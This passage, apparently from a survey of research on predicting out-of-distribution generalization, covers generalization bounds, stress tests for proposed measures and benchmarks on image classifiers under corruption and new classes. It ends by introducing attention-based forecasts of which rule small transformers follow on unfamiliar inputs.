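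An overparameterized algorithm that learns one set of rules well must do badly on others. If both sets often produce the same training examples, nobody can tell from the examples which set produced them. Gastpar and colleagues calculate the effect for a case with 11 labels, where the error is always either 0 or 91 percent. Any estimate of that error, even one made with full knowledge of the algorithm, is off by at least 45 percentage points in more than 40 percent of cases. Guessing at random between the two values would be wrong 50 percent of the time.

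To avoid this, they suggest either stating which distributions a bound is meant for or making assumptions about the algorithm that rule out this kind of learning. *Which Algorithms Have Tight Generalization Bounds?* (Gastpar, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) takes the first approach and fixes a collection of distributions in advance. It proves that algorithms with certain inductive biases that make them unstable have no tight bounds, and that algorithms whose loss is stable enough do. It also relates the existence of tight bounds to the conditional variance of the loss. This variance is large in the three-bit example because the error could still be 0 or 50 percent once the training set is known.

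### Realistic networks on realistic data

Defenders of generalization measures can argue that these measures don't need to work for every distribution. The first proof uses randomly labeled pictures, but people don't label real photographs at random. The proof also concerns how close a bound is to the true error, and a loose bound can still rank networks correctly. Gastpar and colleagues accept that one could reject uniform tightness as a goal and instead check whether a bound works in the cases of interest.

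This is a good reply to the theorem, but it means that a measure's reliability has to be tested by experiment. Zhang and Louis tested many measures on standard networks and datasets and found that many are fragile. Small changes in training that barely affect test error can drastically change a measure's value or trend. One example was the jump in ResNet-50's path norm when they switched optimizers. In another, they trained ResNet-50 on 10,000 clothing pictures from FashionMNIST and mislabeled a growing share of them, which raises the test error. With SGD and a learning rate of 0.001, the path norm was between 10,000 and 100,000 and fell as the share of wrong labels grew. With a learning rate of 0.1, it was near zero and rose.

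The PAC-Bayes origin measure is less sensitive to training settings, and researchers regard it as one of the most reliable. It is

√[ (‖w‖²/(4σ²) + ln(n/δ) + 10) / n ],

where ‖w‖ is the length of the list of all the weights, σ is the amount of noise the weights can take, n is the number of training examples and δ is the permitted chance that the bound fails. Zhang and Louis computed it for ResNet-50 on MNIST's handwritten digits, on FashionMNIST and on CIFAR-10. The test errors differed widely, and fell fastest with more data on MNIST and slowest on CIFAR-10. But for a given optimizer and training-set size, the measure had nearly the same value on all three. The labels can affect it only through w and σ, which apparently carry little information about how hard the task is.

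They found a similar problem with compression bounds by Lotfi and colleagues (2022), which are among the tightest available. These bounds add a complexity term to the training error of a compressed version of the network. As the training set grew, the complexity term stayed almost flat, while the compressed network's training error followed the test error. The bounds are therefore tight mostly because they measure how well the compressed network fits the training data.

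Zhang and Louis compared measures by training networks of three architectures on FashionMNIST and CIFAR-10, with seven learning rates, two optimizers, two stopping rules and eight seeds. They paired networks that had the same architecture and dataset and whose test errors were within 1 percentage point of each other, then calculated how much each measure differed within a pair. The table converts their scores into the typical ratio between the higher and lower value in each pair.

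| Measure | Typical ratio at nearly equal test error |
|---|---|
| Number of weights | 1.0 |
| PAC-Bayes origin, magnitude-aware | 1.1 |
| Inverse margin | 1.2 |
| PAC-Bayes origin | 1.7 |
| Path norm | 2.9 |
| Frobenius distance from starting weights | 4.1 |
| Product of spectral norms | about 10²⁸ |

For most of the unstable measures, the differences were not just due to random seeds.

Taking a root of a measure makes its ratio smaller without changing how it orders networks. For ResNet-50 on CIFAR-10, the product of spectral norms has a ratio of about 10²³, but its 50th root has a ratio of only 2.9. The ratios therefore show that a fixed cut-off would be useless, but they don't show how often the measure ranks two networks wrongly. The number of weights gets a perfect score because training doesn't change it, and Zhang and Louis stress that stability alone doesn't make a measure good.

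Equal test error also doesn't mean that two networks compute the same function. The shape and location networks have the same error on held-out pictures, but a measure that gave them very different values might be what a developer needs. Zhang and Louis agree with a version of this objection, that the optimizer affects which function a network learns and a measure should reflect this. They recommend comparing optimizers either at matched points in training, such as when each network first fits all its training examples, or with changes that provably don't change the function.

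### Weights that grow while the function stays the same

A measure probably fails in a new setting partly because training can change the scale of the weights without much effect on the network's answers. Once a network classifies all its training examples correctly, it can still lower its cross-entropy by making its logits larger. Zhang and Louis suggest that Adam amplifies this growth and that SGD with momentum restrains it. In their experiments with ResNet-50 on FashionMNIST, the path norm under SGD was around 500 and slowly declined after the network had fitted its training images. Under Adam, it climbed from about 0.01 to 1 and kept rising after the network had fitted the images.

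The drift is easiest to see in a scale-invariant network, where multiplying all the weights by the same positive number leaves the outputs unchanged. Normalization layers make many modern networks nearly scale-invariant. Suppose one copy of such a network has weights ten times as large as another's. Its gradient is then a tenth as large. To change its weights by the same proportion, it needs steps ten times as long, which requires a learning rate 100 times as high.

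Zhang and Louis use this fact to prove that two different training schedules are equivalent. One keeps the learning rate and weight decay fixed. In the other, the learning rate grows exponentially and the weight decay changes to match. At step t, the second network's weights are α^(−t) times the first's, where α is a constant below 1, and both networks compute the same function. With α = 0.9, the second network's weights are about 38,000 times as large after 100 steps. In their test on a small digit classifier, the path norm and the PAC-Bayes measures rose by many orders of magnitude while the test error stayed at about 10 percent.

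As with the rescaling of ReLU layers, a measure can avoid this failure by ignoring scale, but that isn't enough to make it reliable. Adaptive sharpness is unaffected by the main rescalings, yet the fine-tuned CLIP networks with higher adaptive sharpness tended to generalize better, when they were expected to generalize worse.

Differences in the training rule, as well as in scale, may cause a measure to fail in a new setting. In linear regression with more weights than examples, many solutions fit the data exactly, and the training rule determines which one training reaches. Zhang and Louis showed in earlier work that the same norm can either level off or keep changing as the training set grows, depending on which kind of solution the rule favours. They think changing a deep network's optimizer may have a similar effect.

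### A bound on functions instead of weights

Zhang and Louis contrast these measures with a bound that does not use the trained weights at all. Valle-Pérez and Louis (2020), in *Generalization bounds for deep learning*, derived it from PAC-Bayes theory. Imagine setting a network's weights at random, without training, and let P be the probability that it happens to label every training example correctly. Statisticians call P the marginal likelihood. For two classes, the bound on the error rate ε is

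−ln(1 − ε) < [ ln(1/P) + ln n + ln(1/δ) + ln(1/γ) ] / (n − 1),

where δ and γ are small permitted chances of failure. It applies to a function drawn at random from those that fit the training data, with each function weighted by how often random weights produce it.

Here is how the bound changes with P for 10,000 training examples, with δ and γ both set to 0.01:

| Training labels | ln(1/P) | Bound on error |
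|---|---|---|
| Fairly easy for the architecture | 1,000 | 10% |
| Harder | 3,000 | 26% |
| No more likely than any other labelling | 6,931 | 50% |

In the last row, the architecture has no useful bias toward the correct labels, and the bound is no better than chance. The bound can be much lower for real data because random weights produce some functions far more often than others. Ebtekar and colleagues cite a proof that in wide networks, a disproportionate share of the possible weights compute functions that much narrower networks can also compute. If the correct labels follow such a function, P is relatively high.

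In experiments by Zhang and Louis, the bound ranked MNIST, FashionMNIST and CIFAR-10 correctly by difficulty, rose steadily with the share of wrong labels, and fell with the error as the training set grew. They also shuffled the pixels of MNIST pictures. A fully connected network has no built-in information about which pixels are neighbours, so applying the same shuffle to every picture leaves its task unchanged. Its test error stayed at about 3 percent and the bound at 14.2 percent. When each picture was given its own random shuffle, the error rose to about 50 percent and the bound to 53.2 percent. The path norm for these separately shuffled pictures ranged from 0.1 to 6.6, depending on the optimizer and stopping rule, and some of these values were lower than those for unshuffled pictures.

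The bound is steady partly because P depends only on the architecture and the labelled training data. Changing the optimizer, learning rate or length of training doesn't change P. The bound therefore can't help anyone choose between two networks with the same architecture and training set, even if one uses shape and the other uses location, because both get the same value.

It also can't reflect feature learning, the way training reshapes a network's hidden layers to suit the task. Calculating P exactly is impractical, so researchers approximate the network by a Gaussian process, a statistical model that describes infinitely wide networks. Real networks sometimes do better than this approximation, and Zhang and Louis say that explaining when and why is one of the main open problems. They use the bound to calibrate other measures rather than treating it as definitive, and accept that it may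 be misleading for networks trained with heavy data augmentation.

How well the bound predicts failure also depends on how the data shift. If the pixels were shuffled in the deployment pictures but not in the training pictures, the bound would stay the same, however badly the network performed.

### Tests for a proposed measure

Zhang and Louis want anyone who proposes a generalization measure to report how it behaves under a minimum set of stress tests, as they would report error bars. The minimum set covers training settings, data difficulty and continued training. Together with their other experiments, it suggests this list:

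1. **Change the weights but not the function**, by rescaling or with the growing learning rate. The measure should stay exactly the same.
2. **Change the learning rate and the optimizer.** If the test error hardly moves, the measure shouldn't shift by orders of magnitude or reverse its trend.
3. **Keep training after the network fits all its training examples.** The measure should settle down when the network's answers do.
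4. **Make the task harder**, with more difficult datasets or a growing share of wrong labels. The measure should rise with the error.
5. **Add training data.** The measure should fall at roughly the rate the error does.
6. **Shuffle the pixels.** The measure should ignore a shuffle that leaves the task unchanged and react to one that destroys the information in the pictures.

The number of weights passes the first three tests and fails the fourth. The path norm fails the second and third, and the PAC-Bayes origin measure fails the first and fourth. The marginal-likelihood bound does well on all six.

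All of these tests concern error on the training distribution. A measure meant for shifted data also needs to be tested on networks that have the same held-out error but perform differently under a shift chosen in advance, such as the fine-tuned BERT copies on HANS. The marginal-likelihood bound would fail this test because it would give all those copies the same value.

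## Tests on image classifiers under distribution shift

Two studies from 2026 tested whether measures computed on familiar pictures can predict how an image classifier handles unfamiliar ones. One added noise and other corruptions to the pictures, and the other also introduced classes the networks had never learned. Good predictors for one kind of shift were often poor predictors for the other.

### Forty measures on corrupted pictures

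Nakai and colleagues trained three kinds of convolutional network on CIFAR-10: a plain three-layer network, a 32-layer ResNet, and Network in Network, an older design whose depth and width they also varied. They combined different optimizers, learning rates, batch sizes, and amounts of dropout and weight decay, and completed 12,975 training runs. They then tested the networks on CIFAR-10-C, a version of the CIFAR-10 test set with corrupted pictures, and CIFAR-10-P, a version with short sequences in which a picture changes slightly from frame to frame.

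They computed 40 measures, in six families, from the training pictures. Four of the families are familiar: size and output statistics, norms and margins, sharpness, and measures of the gradients. The fifth is information criteria, which are penalties for complexity that statisticians add to the training loss. The sixth is calibration, which compares a network's confidence with its accuracy. If a network is 95 percent confident on average about some pictures and gets 90 percent of them right, its calibration error on them is 5 percentage points.

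Two measures mattered most. One is magnitude-aware sharpness, computed differently than in the 2019 study. It adds random noise to each layer in proportion to the spread of that layer's weights, takes the largest rise in loss over several draws, and multiplies that rise by the typical distance a weight moved during training.

The other is the input-gradient norm, the length of the vector of slopes of the loss with respect to each pixel. It should help with noisy pictures because it indicates how much small changes in the pixels can change the loss. If the norm is 2 and the noise in each pixel has a standard deviation of 0.05, the loss typically changes by about 2 × 0.05 = 0.1. With a norm of 4, the change would be twice as large. This is a linear approximation, so it is less reliable for strong noise.

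The first test used the granulated Kendall score, Ψ. The table shows Ψ averaged over the three architectures. A positive Ψ means that gaps tend to be larger when the measure is higher.

| Measure | Training to clean test | Training to corrupted | Training to perturbed | Clean test to corrupted | Clean test to perturbed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Magnitude-aware sharpness | 0.15 | 0.21 | 0.29 | 0.09 | 0.13 |
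| Adaptive sharpness | 0.19 | 0.14 | 0.24 | 0.06 | 0.08 |
| Input-gradient norm | −0.03 | 0.18 | 0.22 | 0.15 | 0.22 |
| Distance from starting weights | −0.13 | 0.00 | −0.06 | 0.07 | 0.02 |

None of these correlations is strong. Even a correlation of 0.29 means that only about 65 percent of pairs are in the right order. The input-gradient norm had almost no relationship with the ordinary gap but a modest one with the gap on altered pictures, so a test on clean pictures alone can mislead.

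The last two columns leave out training accuracy and compare only the clean and altered test sets. Magnitude-aware sharpness loses more than half its score there, which suggests that much of its success came from tracking the ordinary gap between training and clean test accuracy. The input-gradient norm keeps most of its score, but that score is an average, and it varies widely between architectures. On corrupted pictures, it was 0.32 for Network in Network and only 0.05 for the plain network.

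The calibration measures were similarly uneven. On corrupted images, they averaged 0.36 for Network in Network, 0.09 for the ResNet and 0.04 for the plain network.

Nakai and colleagues also computed the sign-error in each environment. For Network in Network on corrupted images, many measures did no better than chance when only the learning rate differed, but a wider range did well when only the weight decay differed. Measures that look useful on average would therefore give little help to someone tuning the learning rate.

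### Choosing one network from a pool

A correlation does not show what happens when someone uses a measure to make a choice. Nakai and colleagues tested this directly by letting each measure pick one network from a pool. They scored the choice by normalized regret:

normalized regret = (gap of the chosen network − smallest gap in the pool) / (largest gap − smallest gap).

The gap here is training accuracy minus accuracy on the altered pictures. Suppose four networks have gaps of 22, 25, 30 and 42 points, and a measure picks the second. Its regret is 25 − 22 = 3 points and the range is 42 − 22 = 20 points, so its normalized regret is 3/20 = 0.15. Normalized regret is 0 for the best choice, 1 for the worst, and 0.39 on average for a random choice from this pool.

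There were 26 pools, 13 for each altered test set. The networks in a pool shared an architecture and came from the same hyperparameter sweep. In the main analysis, Nakai and colleagues kept only networks with a training cross-entropy of at most 0.01, which left 9,682 runs. The last column of the table shows the results without this threshold.

| How the network was chosen | Mean normalized regret | 95% interval | Choice in best fifth of pool | Regret without threshold |
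|---|---|---|---|---|
| Magnitude-aware sharpness | 0.132 | 0.084–0.188 | 58% | 0.071 |
| Input-gradient norm | 0.135 | 0.088–0.189 | 65% | 0.144 |
| Clean validation accuracy | 0.178 | 0.111–0.255 | 58% | 0.300 |
| Training cross-entropy | 0.195 | 0.122–0.275 | 50% | 0.292 |
| Clean validation loss | 0.435 | 0.302–0.573 | 23% | 0.370 |
| Random choice | 0.394 | 0.360–0.426 | 20% | 0.478 |

The two best internal measures clearly beat a random choice, but it is much less clear that they beat validation accuracy, which a developer can get by holding out some training pictures. The intervals overlap a good deal. They are also probably too narrow, because the resampling treated the pools as independent even though the same trained networks appear in pools for both altered test sets.

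The possible benefit is also small. In a pool where the gaps span 20 points, the difference between 0.132 and 0.178 is worth about 0.9 points. The difference between 0.132 and a random choice is worth about 5 points. (The actual spans vary between pools, and normalized regret hides them.)

The choice of measure within a family mattered more than the choice of family:

| Family | Number of measures | Average regret | Best and worst measure |
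|---|---|---|---|
| Gradients | 5 | 0.221 | 0.135, 0.465 |
| Calibration | 5 | 0.223 | 0.206, 0.265 |
| Information criteria | 3 | 0.242 | 0.175, 0.351 |
| Sharpness | 12 | 0.291 | 0.132, 0.659 |
| Size and output statistics | 5 | 0.334 | 0.195, 0.581 |
| Norms and margins | 10 | 0.504 | 0.185, 0.753 |

The sharpness family contains the best of all 40 measures, but also a PAC-Bayes measure that did far worse than chance, so "choose the flatter network" is not a usable rule without a definition of flatness. The worst measure was the distance from the starting weights. The network whose weights had moved least was usually much closer to the worst in the pool than to the best.

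The ranking of families also changed with the architecture. Information criteria had the lowest average regret for the plain network (0.173), and calibration had the lowest for Network in Network (0.136). For the ResNet, the best family averaged 0.307, not far below the 0.364 from choosing at random.

### How the loss threshold changes the question

Nakai and colleagues did not fix the threshold of 0.01 in advance, so they could have chosen, even unintentionally, one that favored a particular measure. They therefore repeated the analysis with thresholds of 0.005 and 0.02, which gave similar results for the comparisons they checked, and with no threshold, which gave different results.

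Without the threshold, magnitude-aware sharpness seems to do much better than validation accuracy, with a regret of 0.071 compared with 0.300, and the intervals no longer overlap. But a model with a small gap can still be inaccurate, and removing the threshold makes that problem much worse.

Suppose network A correctly classifies 100 percent of its training pictures and 72 percent of the corrupted ones, while network B correctly classifies 80 percent and 60 percent. The gap between the two accuracies is 28 points for A and 20 for B, so a measure that picks B gets a lower regret than one that picks A, even though A is more accurate on the corrupted pictures.

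The threshold rules out networks like B. When a network gets a picture wrong, it gives the correct class a probability of at most one half, so the cross-entropy on that picture is at least ln 2, or 0.69. If the average cross-entropy over the training pictures is at most 0.01, at most 0.01/0.69, or about 1.4 percent, of the answers can be wrong. Every network in the filtered pools therefore has at least 98.6 percent training accuracy, and the network with the smallest gap has an accuracy on altered pictures within 1.4 points of the highest in its pool.

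The threshold makes the results more relevant to deployment, even though its value was arbitrary. Without it, some measures probably score well for finding networks that had learned little. The path norm is a likely example, since its regret fell from 0.435 to 0.153 when the poorly fitted networks were included again. Validation accuracy would do worse in the same comparison because it ranks networks like A highly.

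Other checks show that the evidence is narrow. On CIFAR-10-C alone, magnitude-aware sharpness had a regret of 0.160, close to validation accuracy's 0.170. Its lead was larger on CIFAR-10-P, where its regret was 0.104 and validation accuracy's was 0.186.

The severity of the corruption may also matter. Validation accuracy had a regret of 0.13 and 0.17 at the two mildest levels, but between 0.33 and 0.37 at the three strongest. The regret of ordinary sharpness, measured by a single uphill step, stayed between 0.05 and 0.14 at every level. Accuracy on clean images would plausibly become less informative as corruption increases, but each level had only four to ten pools.

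Nakai and colleagues also chose measures by how well they worked on one altered test set, then tried them on the other. Measures chosen on corrupted pictures had a regret of 0.196 on perturbed ones, and the regret in the opposite direction was 0.274. Both results beat choosing a network at random, but measures chosen on clean pictures did slightly better, with regrets of 0.159 and 0.207. The transfer was easy because both test sets used Gaussian noise of the same severity. The main correlation runs on CIFAR-10-P also used Gaussian noise, so the results may not apply to blur or fog, and are even less likely to apply to photographs from a new camera.

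They may not apply to larger networks either. Andriushchenko and colleagues tested transformers and fine-tuned CLIP networks on shifted images, and the sharper networks often did better when they were expected to do worse.

### The geometry of a class

Chou and colleagues studied the activations instead of the weights. They treated the last hidden layer's activations for all the images in a class as a cloud of points, and asked whether the shape of these clouds predicts how useful the layer will be for classes outside the training set.

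The simplest description of a cloud's shape is its **participation ratio**, which estimates how many directions it spreads out in. If λ₁, λ₂ and so on are the variances along the cloud's main directions, the ratio is

(λ₁ + λ₂ + …)² / (λ₁² + λ₂² + …).

Three directions with equal variance give 3. Variances of 9, 1 and 0 give 100/82, or about 1.2, because nearly all the variance is along one direction.

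The participation ratio weights every point in the cloud equally, although some points matter more for telling the classes apart. A support vector machine's boundary, for instance, depends only on the examples closest to it. Chou and colleagues therefore also used the GLUE (Geometry Linked to Untangling Efficiency) framework, which gives more weight to the points that matter for classification.

GLUE starts from a thought experiment. Project the activations onto a random subspace with fewer dimensions, and check whether flat boundaries can still separate the classes. The critical number N is the fewest dimensions for which this works at least half the time. Well-separated classes survive a drastic projection, so they have a low N. For P classes,

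N = P × D / [U × (1 + 1/R²)].

The three quantities on the right, apart from P, describe the clouds:

- The **effective dimension**, D, is similar to the participation ratio but concentrates on variation that matters for separating the classes.
- The **effective radius**, R, is the spread of a cloud relative to the size of its centre.
- The **utility**, U, runs from 0 to 1 and is low when the network has compressed its classes without making them much easier to separate.

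For example, with two classes, D = 10, R = 1 and U = 0.9, the formula gives N = 20/1.8, or about 11. If training then shrinks the clouds to R = 0.1 without changing D, the term in brackets rises from 2 to 101. If N falls only to 5, the utility U must have dropped to 20/(5 × 101), or about 0.04, so most of the compression did not help separate the two classes.

Chou and colleagues found that a low effective dimension is a bad sign for performance on new classes, even though it makes the training classes easier to separate.

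They compared these markers with two from earlier work. **Neural collapse** is the tendency of each class to shrink towards a single point late in training. They measured it by dividing the variation within classes by the variation between classes, so a lower value means more collapse. **Numerical rank** counts the directions in which a class's variance is at least a thousandth of its largest variance. For variances of 9, 1 and 0.001, the numerical rank is 2.

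### New classes and corrupted pictures

The first experiments used networks from five families (ResNet, VGG, MobileNet, EfficientNet and DenseNet) trained on CIFAR-10. For each architecture and optimizer, Chou and colleagues combined four learning rates with four amounts of weight decay and three random seeds. All the networks had more than 99 percent training accuracy and between 88 and 95 percent test accuracy.

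They then froze each network and trained a linear probe on its last hidden layer to recognize the classes of CIFAR-100, which don't overlap with those of CIFAR-10. Networks with similar accuracy on CIFAR-10 could differ widely on this task, which makes the experiment a good test of underspecification.

Effective dimension, utility and participation ratio each correlated positively with probe accuracy. This held across architectures, two optimizers and several network sizes, and also when the new classes came from ImageNet. Test accuracy, activation sparsity and logit statistics correlated weakly or inconsistently with probe accuracy. Numerical rank correlated well in most cases but not in a few, such as a 19-layer VGG trained with SGD. The neural-collapse measure was less consistent.

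The geometric markers worked almost as well when Chou and colleagues computed them from training images instead of test images. A developer could therefore use them without setting aside any data, although they require class labels.

They suggest overspecialization as the explanation. A network that keeps only the few features it needs for ten classes has lost information that other classes might require. This fits the results, but the experiments don't show that reducing a network's dimension causes worse transfer. High dimension isn't good in itself, because untrained networks have it too. The comparison only makes sense between networks that have learned the original task about equally well.

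Low dimension also does not indicate which features a network has kept. The shape and location networks could both represent each class in few dimensions, but only the location network fails when the objects move.

Chou and colleagues got a different result when they tested the same kind of networks on the corrupted images in CIFAR-10-C. They used the networks' own answers because the classes had not changed. Ordinary test accuracy was the best predictor, though not for every corruption. How the geometric markers related to accuracy depended on the type of corruption, and the rule that higher dimension is better did not hold.

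This result does not necessarily conflict with the benchmark by Nakai and colleagues. Two internal measures had lower regret than validation accuracy in that benchmark, but the difference was within the margin of error, and Chou and colleagues did not test the sharpness measure or the input-gradient norm. In both studies, clean accuracy was a strong baseline when the images were corrupted but the classes stayed the same.

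### Choosing between two sets of ImageNet weights

The most practical test in either study used public models. The PyTorch software library offers two sets of weights, v1 and v2, for many architectures trained on ImageNet. The v2 weights are more accurate on ImageNet, so most people would choose them. Chou and colleagues took 20 architectures and asked which set would do better on nine other datasets, including pets, flowers, cars, aircraft and skin lesions. As before, they froze the networks and trained linear probes.

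Their rule came from the CIFAR-10 experiments, so they did not fit it to these models. It selects the weights with the higher effective dimension and the higher utility if both differences exceed the combined standard errors, and otherwise selects neither.

Three of the architectures show how differently the rule can turn out:

| Architecture | Weights | Effective dimension | Utility | ImageNet accuracy | Cars | Aircraft | Verdict correct |
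|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RegNet Y (1.6GF) | v1 | 11.06 | 0.933 | 78.0% | 53.9% | 42.8% | 8 of 9 |
| | v2 | 8.60 | 0.909 | 80.9% | 40.6% | 25.9% | |
| Wide ResNet-50 | v1 | 9.19 | 0.914 | 78.5% | 42.3% | 27.6% | 8 of 9 |
| | v2 | 10.59 | 0.925 | 81.6% | 47.5% | 28.0% | |
| ViT-H/14 | v1 | 9.89 | 0.946 | 85.7% | 85.5% | 46.9% | 1 of 9 |
| | v2 | 8.32 | 0.907 | 88.6% | 88.9% | 55.2% | |

For the RegNet, choosing by ImageNet accuracy would have lost 17 points on aircraft, which the geometric rule would have avoided. But for the largest vision transformer, the geometric rule would have led to the worse choice.

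In the headline result, the geometric rule was correct in 92 of 126 comparisons (73 percent), while choosing by ImageNet accuracy was correct 37 percent of the time. The two percentages seem to cover different sets of models. The 73 percent covers only the architectures for which the rule produced a result. The 37 percent was reported as 37.22, which matches 67 of the 180 comparisons for all 20 architectures but no whole number out of 126.

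The paper's text and results table also differ in the number of verdicts. The text reports 15 architectures, with 14 in favour of v1 and one in favour of v2. The table lists 14, with 13 in favour of v1. The 73 percent must be based on the table, since 14 architectures and nine datasets make 126 comparisons, while 15 architectures would make 135.

One can use the table to compare the rules on the same 14 architectures:

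| Rule | All 14 | Three vision transformers | Other 11 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Higher dimension and utility | 92 of 126 (73%) | 12 of 27 (44%) | 80 of 99 (81%) |
| Higher ImageNet accuracy | 40 of 126 (32%) | 14 of 27 (52%) | 26 of 99 (26%) |
| Always v1 | 85 of 126 (67%) | 12 of 27 (44%) | 73 of 99 (74%) |

(One comparison is a tie, which counts as wrong for every rule.)

In the comparisons where the geometric rule gave a verdict, ImageNet accuracy was right only 32 percent of the time, compared with 37 percent overall. If the overall figure of 37.22 percent is 67 out of 180, accuracy was right in 27 of the 54 comparisons where the rule gave no verdict. So the rule tended to give a verdict in cases where accuracy was misleading, which is useful.

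The last row is less favorable to the rule, which chose v1 for 13 of the 14 architectures and so barely differs from always choosing v1. Its advantage of seven comparisons over that baseline comes entirely from the Wide ResNet. The table is therefore good evidence that the v2 training recipes often harm transfer, but much weaker evidence that geometry can identify which architectures are exceptions.

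The 126 comparisons are also far from independent. Each architecture contributes nine, and eight of the 14 architectures are RegNets.

The rule may have failed on the vision transformers because Chou and colleagues compared different kinds of weights for them. For the other architectures, v1 and v2 are alternative training recipes, but for the transformers, v1 is weights with a linear classifier for ImageNet and v2 is weights fine-tuned end to end. The rule predicted that fine-tuning would harm transfer, but it helped the two larger transformers on more datasets than it hurt them. With only three transformers, nobody can tell whether the architecture or the different comparison caused the failure.

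Other markers did about as well as effective dimension and utility, and some did slightly better. Neural collapse, numerical rank, participation ratio, the average distance within a class, and pairs of these markers were right between 62 and 76 percent of the time. Each marker yielded a prediction only when the two sets of weights differed clearly on it, so these percentages may cover different architectures. The results support the general idea that compressed classes transfer badly more than they support any particular measure of compression.

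The advantage also depends on freezing the network. When Chou and colleagues fine-tuned whole models on images of flowers and cars, v1 and v2 reached similar accuracy, although v1 sometimes learned faster at first. Developers who plan to fine-tune this way therefore have less reason to care about the geometry of the last layer.

### Whether answers survive small changes

An earlier method did well on shifts that keep the classes but change the source of the data. Ng, Cho and colleagues (2022), in *Predicting Out-of-Domain Generalization with Local Manifold Smoothness*, proposed a measure now known as neighbourhood invariance. It works as follows:

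1. Take an unlabelled input from the new source.
2. Make ten slightly altered copies, for example by changing a picture's colours or replacing some words in a sentence.
3. Record the share of copies that get the network's most common answer.
4. Average this share over all the inputs.

If a network classifies eight altered copies of a review as positive and two as negative, that review scores 0.8. A high average score across reviews should mean high accuracy on the new source.

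This measure uses only the network's answers, so it is not an internal measurement. Unlike sharpness or effective dimension, it needs inputs from the deployment distribution. It is still a useful comparison because it shows how much some direct evidence of the shift can improve a forecast.

Ng and colleagues tested it on 3,222 networks and more than 100 pairs of training and test sources. The image networks were trained on one collection of small photographs or digits and tested on another of the same kind. The text networks predicted the star ratings of Amazon reviews from ten product categories, or decided whether one sentence follows from another in ten genres of English. Some of the text networks were convolutional networks trained from scratch, and others were versions of RoBERTa, a pretrained language model.

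The table gives the average τ between each score and accuracy on the new source, for networks trained on the same source. The comparison method is Garg and colleagues' confidence threshold, which also needs unlabelled inputs. For each task, both columns use the version of the method that did best.

| Task and network | Neighbourhood invariance | Confidence threshold |
|---|---|---|
| Images | 0.75 | 0.54 |
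| Reviews, convolutional | 0.68 | 0.51 |
| Reviews, RoBERTa | 0.83 | 0.70 |
| Sentence pairs, convolutional | 0.58 | 0.43 |
| Sentence pairs, RoBERTa | 0.79 | 0.57 |

A τ of 0.83 means that about 91 percent of pairs are in the right order. That is much better than any result in the benchmark by Nakai and colleagues, but the pools were probably easier to rank. Ng and colleagues trained many of the text networks on partly random labels to get a wide enough range of accuracy, and large differences are easier to rank than small ones. Ng and colleagues also found that two simple measures of the weights, the spectral and Frobenius norms, had correlations close to zero or negative.

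The result depends heavily on which alterations are used. For images, a standard mix of changes to colour, contrast and shape gave the 0.75, while erasing random patches gave only 0.21. Someone without labels from the new source would have to guess which alterations are suitable.

Performance also fell on text that was further from the training data. On pairs of sentences from clinical notes, the best τ for convolutional networks was 0.25, compared with 0.53 for the same kind of score on ordinary genres. For RoBERTa, the best τ fell from 0.76 to 0.54. Replacing random words had worked fairly well for RoBERTa on ordinary genres, but gave a τ of almost zero on the clinical notes.

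Ng and colleagues also predicted accuracy itself, with an average error of about 4 percentage points on images. They did this by fitting a line to other networks whose accuracy on the same new source they already knew. That requires labels from the new source, and anyone who has those can test the network directly. Without labels, the measure gives only a ranking.

A network can also give consistent answers that are wrong. A network that calls every picture a star scores a perfect 1. More realistically, a network that relies on location would give the same answers when the colours of the star-and-moon pictures change, so it could score very well and still do no better than chance once the objects move.

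### Which signal for which shift

Taken together, the experiments suggest different measures for different shifts:

| Shift | What the studies tried to predict | Best signal | Data needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Noise, in small convolutional networks | Gap between training and shifted accuracy | Magnitude-aware sharpness or input-gradient norm, with an uncertain lead over validation accuracy | Labelled training data |
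| Several kinds of corruption | Accuracy | Ordinary test accuracy | Labelled held-out data |
| New classes, with a frozen network | Accuracy of a linear probe | Effective dimension, utility or participation ratio | Labelled data from the original classes |
| Same classes from a new source | Accuracy | Neighbourhood invariance | Unlabelled data from the new source |

ImageNet accuracy and dimension can lead to different choices of network. The RegNet's v2 weights have higher ImageNet accuracy, so they would be the natural choice for blurred or noisy photographs of the same classes. Its v1 weights have higher dimension and were far better for recognizing aircraft.

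## Predicting how language models behave on unfamiliar inputs

An image classifier's failures mostly show up as lower accuracy, but a language model can stay fluent and capable on unfamiliar inputs while following a rule its developers didn't intend, or after fine-tuning has changed its dispositions. The aim is then to predict which rule or disposition the model has, as well as how many errors it will make. Some of the methods below give a forecast before deployment, while others can raise an alarm only once a particular input has arrived.

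### Attention patterns and the rule a network follows

In *Can Interpretation Predict Behavior on Unseen Data?*, Li, Kaufmann and colleagues (2025) set up a text version of the star-and-moon problem. They trained 270 small transformers to label strings of parentheses true or false. In the training strings, the true ones nest properly, as in "(())", and the false ones have unequal numbers of opening and closing parentheses. A network can therefore label every training string correctly either by counting or by checking the nesting. A network that counts would label the string ")(" true, while one that checks the nesting would label it false.

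All the networks reached at least 99 percent accuracy on held-out strings like those in training. On 1,000 strings like ")(", the share that each network labelled false ranged from 0 to 100 percent.

Some networks labelled new strings by a rule that the training data contradict. Of the 30 one-layer networks trained without weight decay, 18 labelled the new strings by their first symbol alone. That rule gets half of the false training strings wrong, and the networks did not use it on those. So a list of the rules that fit the training data would not have included the one these networks used on new strings.

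To predict the rule, Li and colleagues looked at attention heads, the parts of a transformer that move information between positions in a text. Each head gives every earlier position a weight, and the weights add up to 1. A position is a violation if the string up to that point has more closing than opening parentheses. Li and colleagues called a head hierarchical if its weights at the end of the string cleanly separated violations from other positions in at least 80 percent of the training-like strings that contain both.

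Among the 180 networks with two or three layers, 96 percent of those with a hierarchical head mostly followed the nesting rule on the new strings. Of the networks that mostly followed the rule, 68 percent had the head. This counts as a forecast because the test for the head uses only data similar to the training data.

Li and colleagues also tested the forecast on networks they had set aside. The results below are AUCs. An AUC is the probability that a randomly chosen network that follows the nesting rule gets a higher score than a randomly chosen one that doesn't, so guessing gives 0.5.

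| Predictor | New networks, familiar settings | New combination of depth and weight decay |
|---|---|---|
| Hierarchical head | 0.85 | 0.73 |
| Fifteen attention statistics | 0.88 | 0.75 |
| Depth, width and weight decay only | 0.95 | 0.54 |

As with the rules of thumb in the 2019 study, someone who knows how similar networks behaved can make better predictions without looking inside the network. The attention patterns are useful when the training settings are new.

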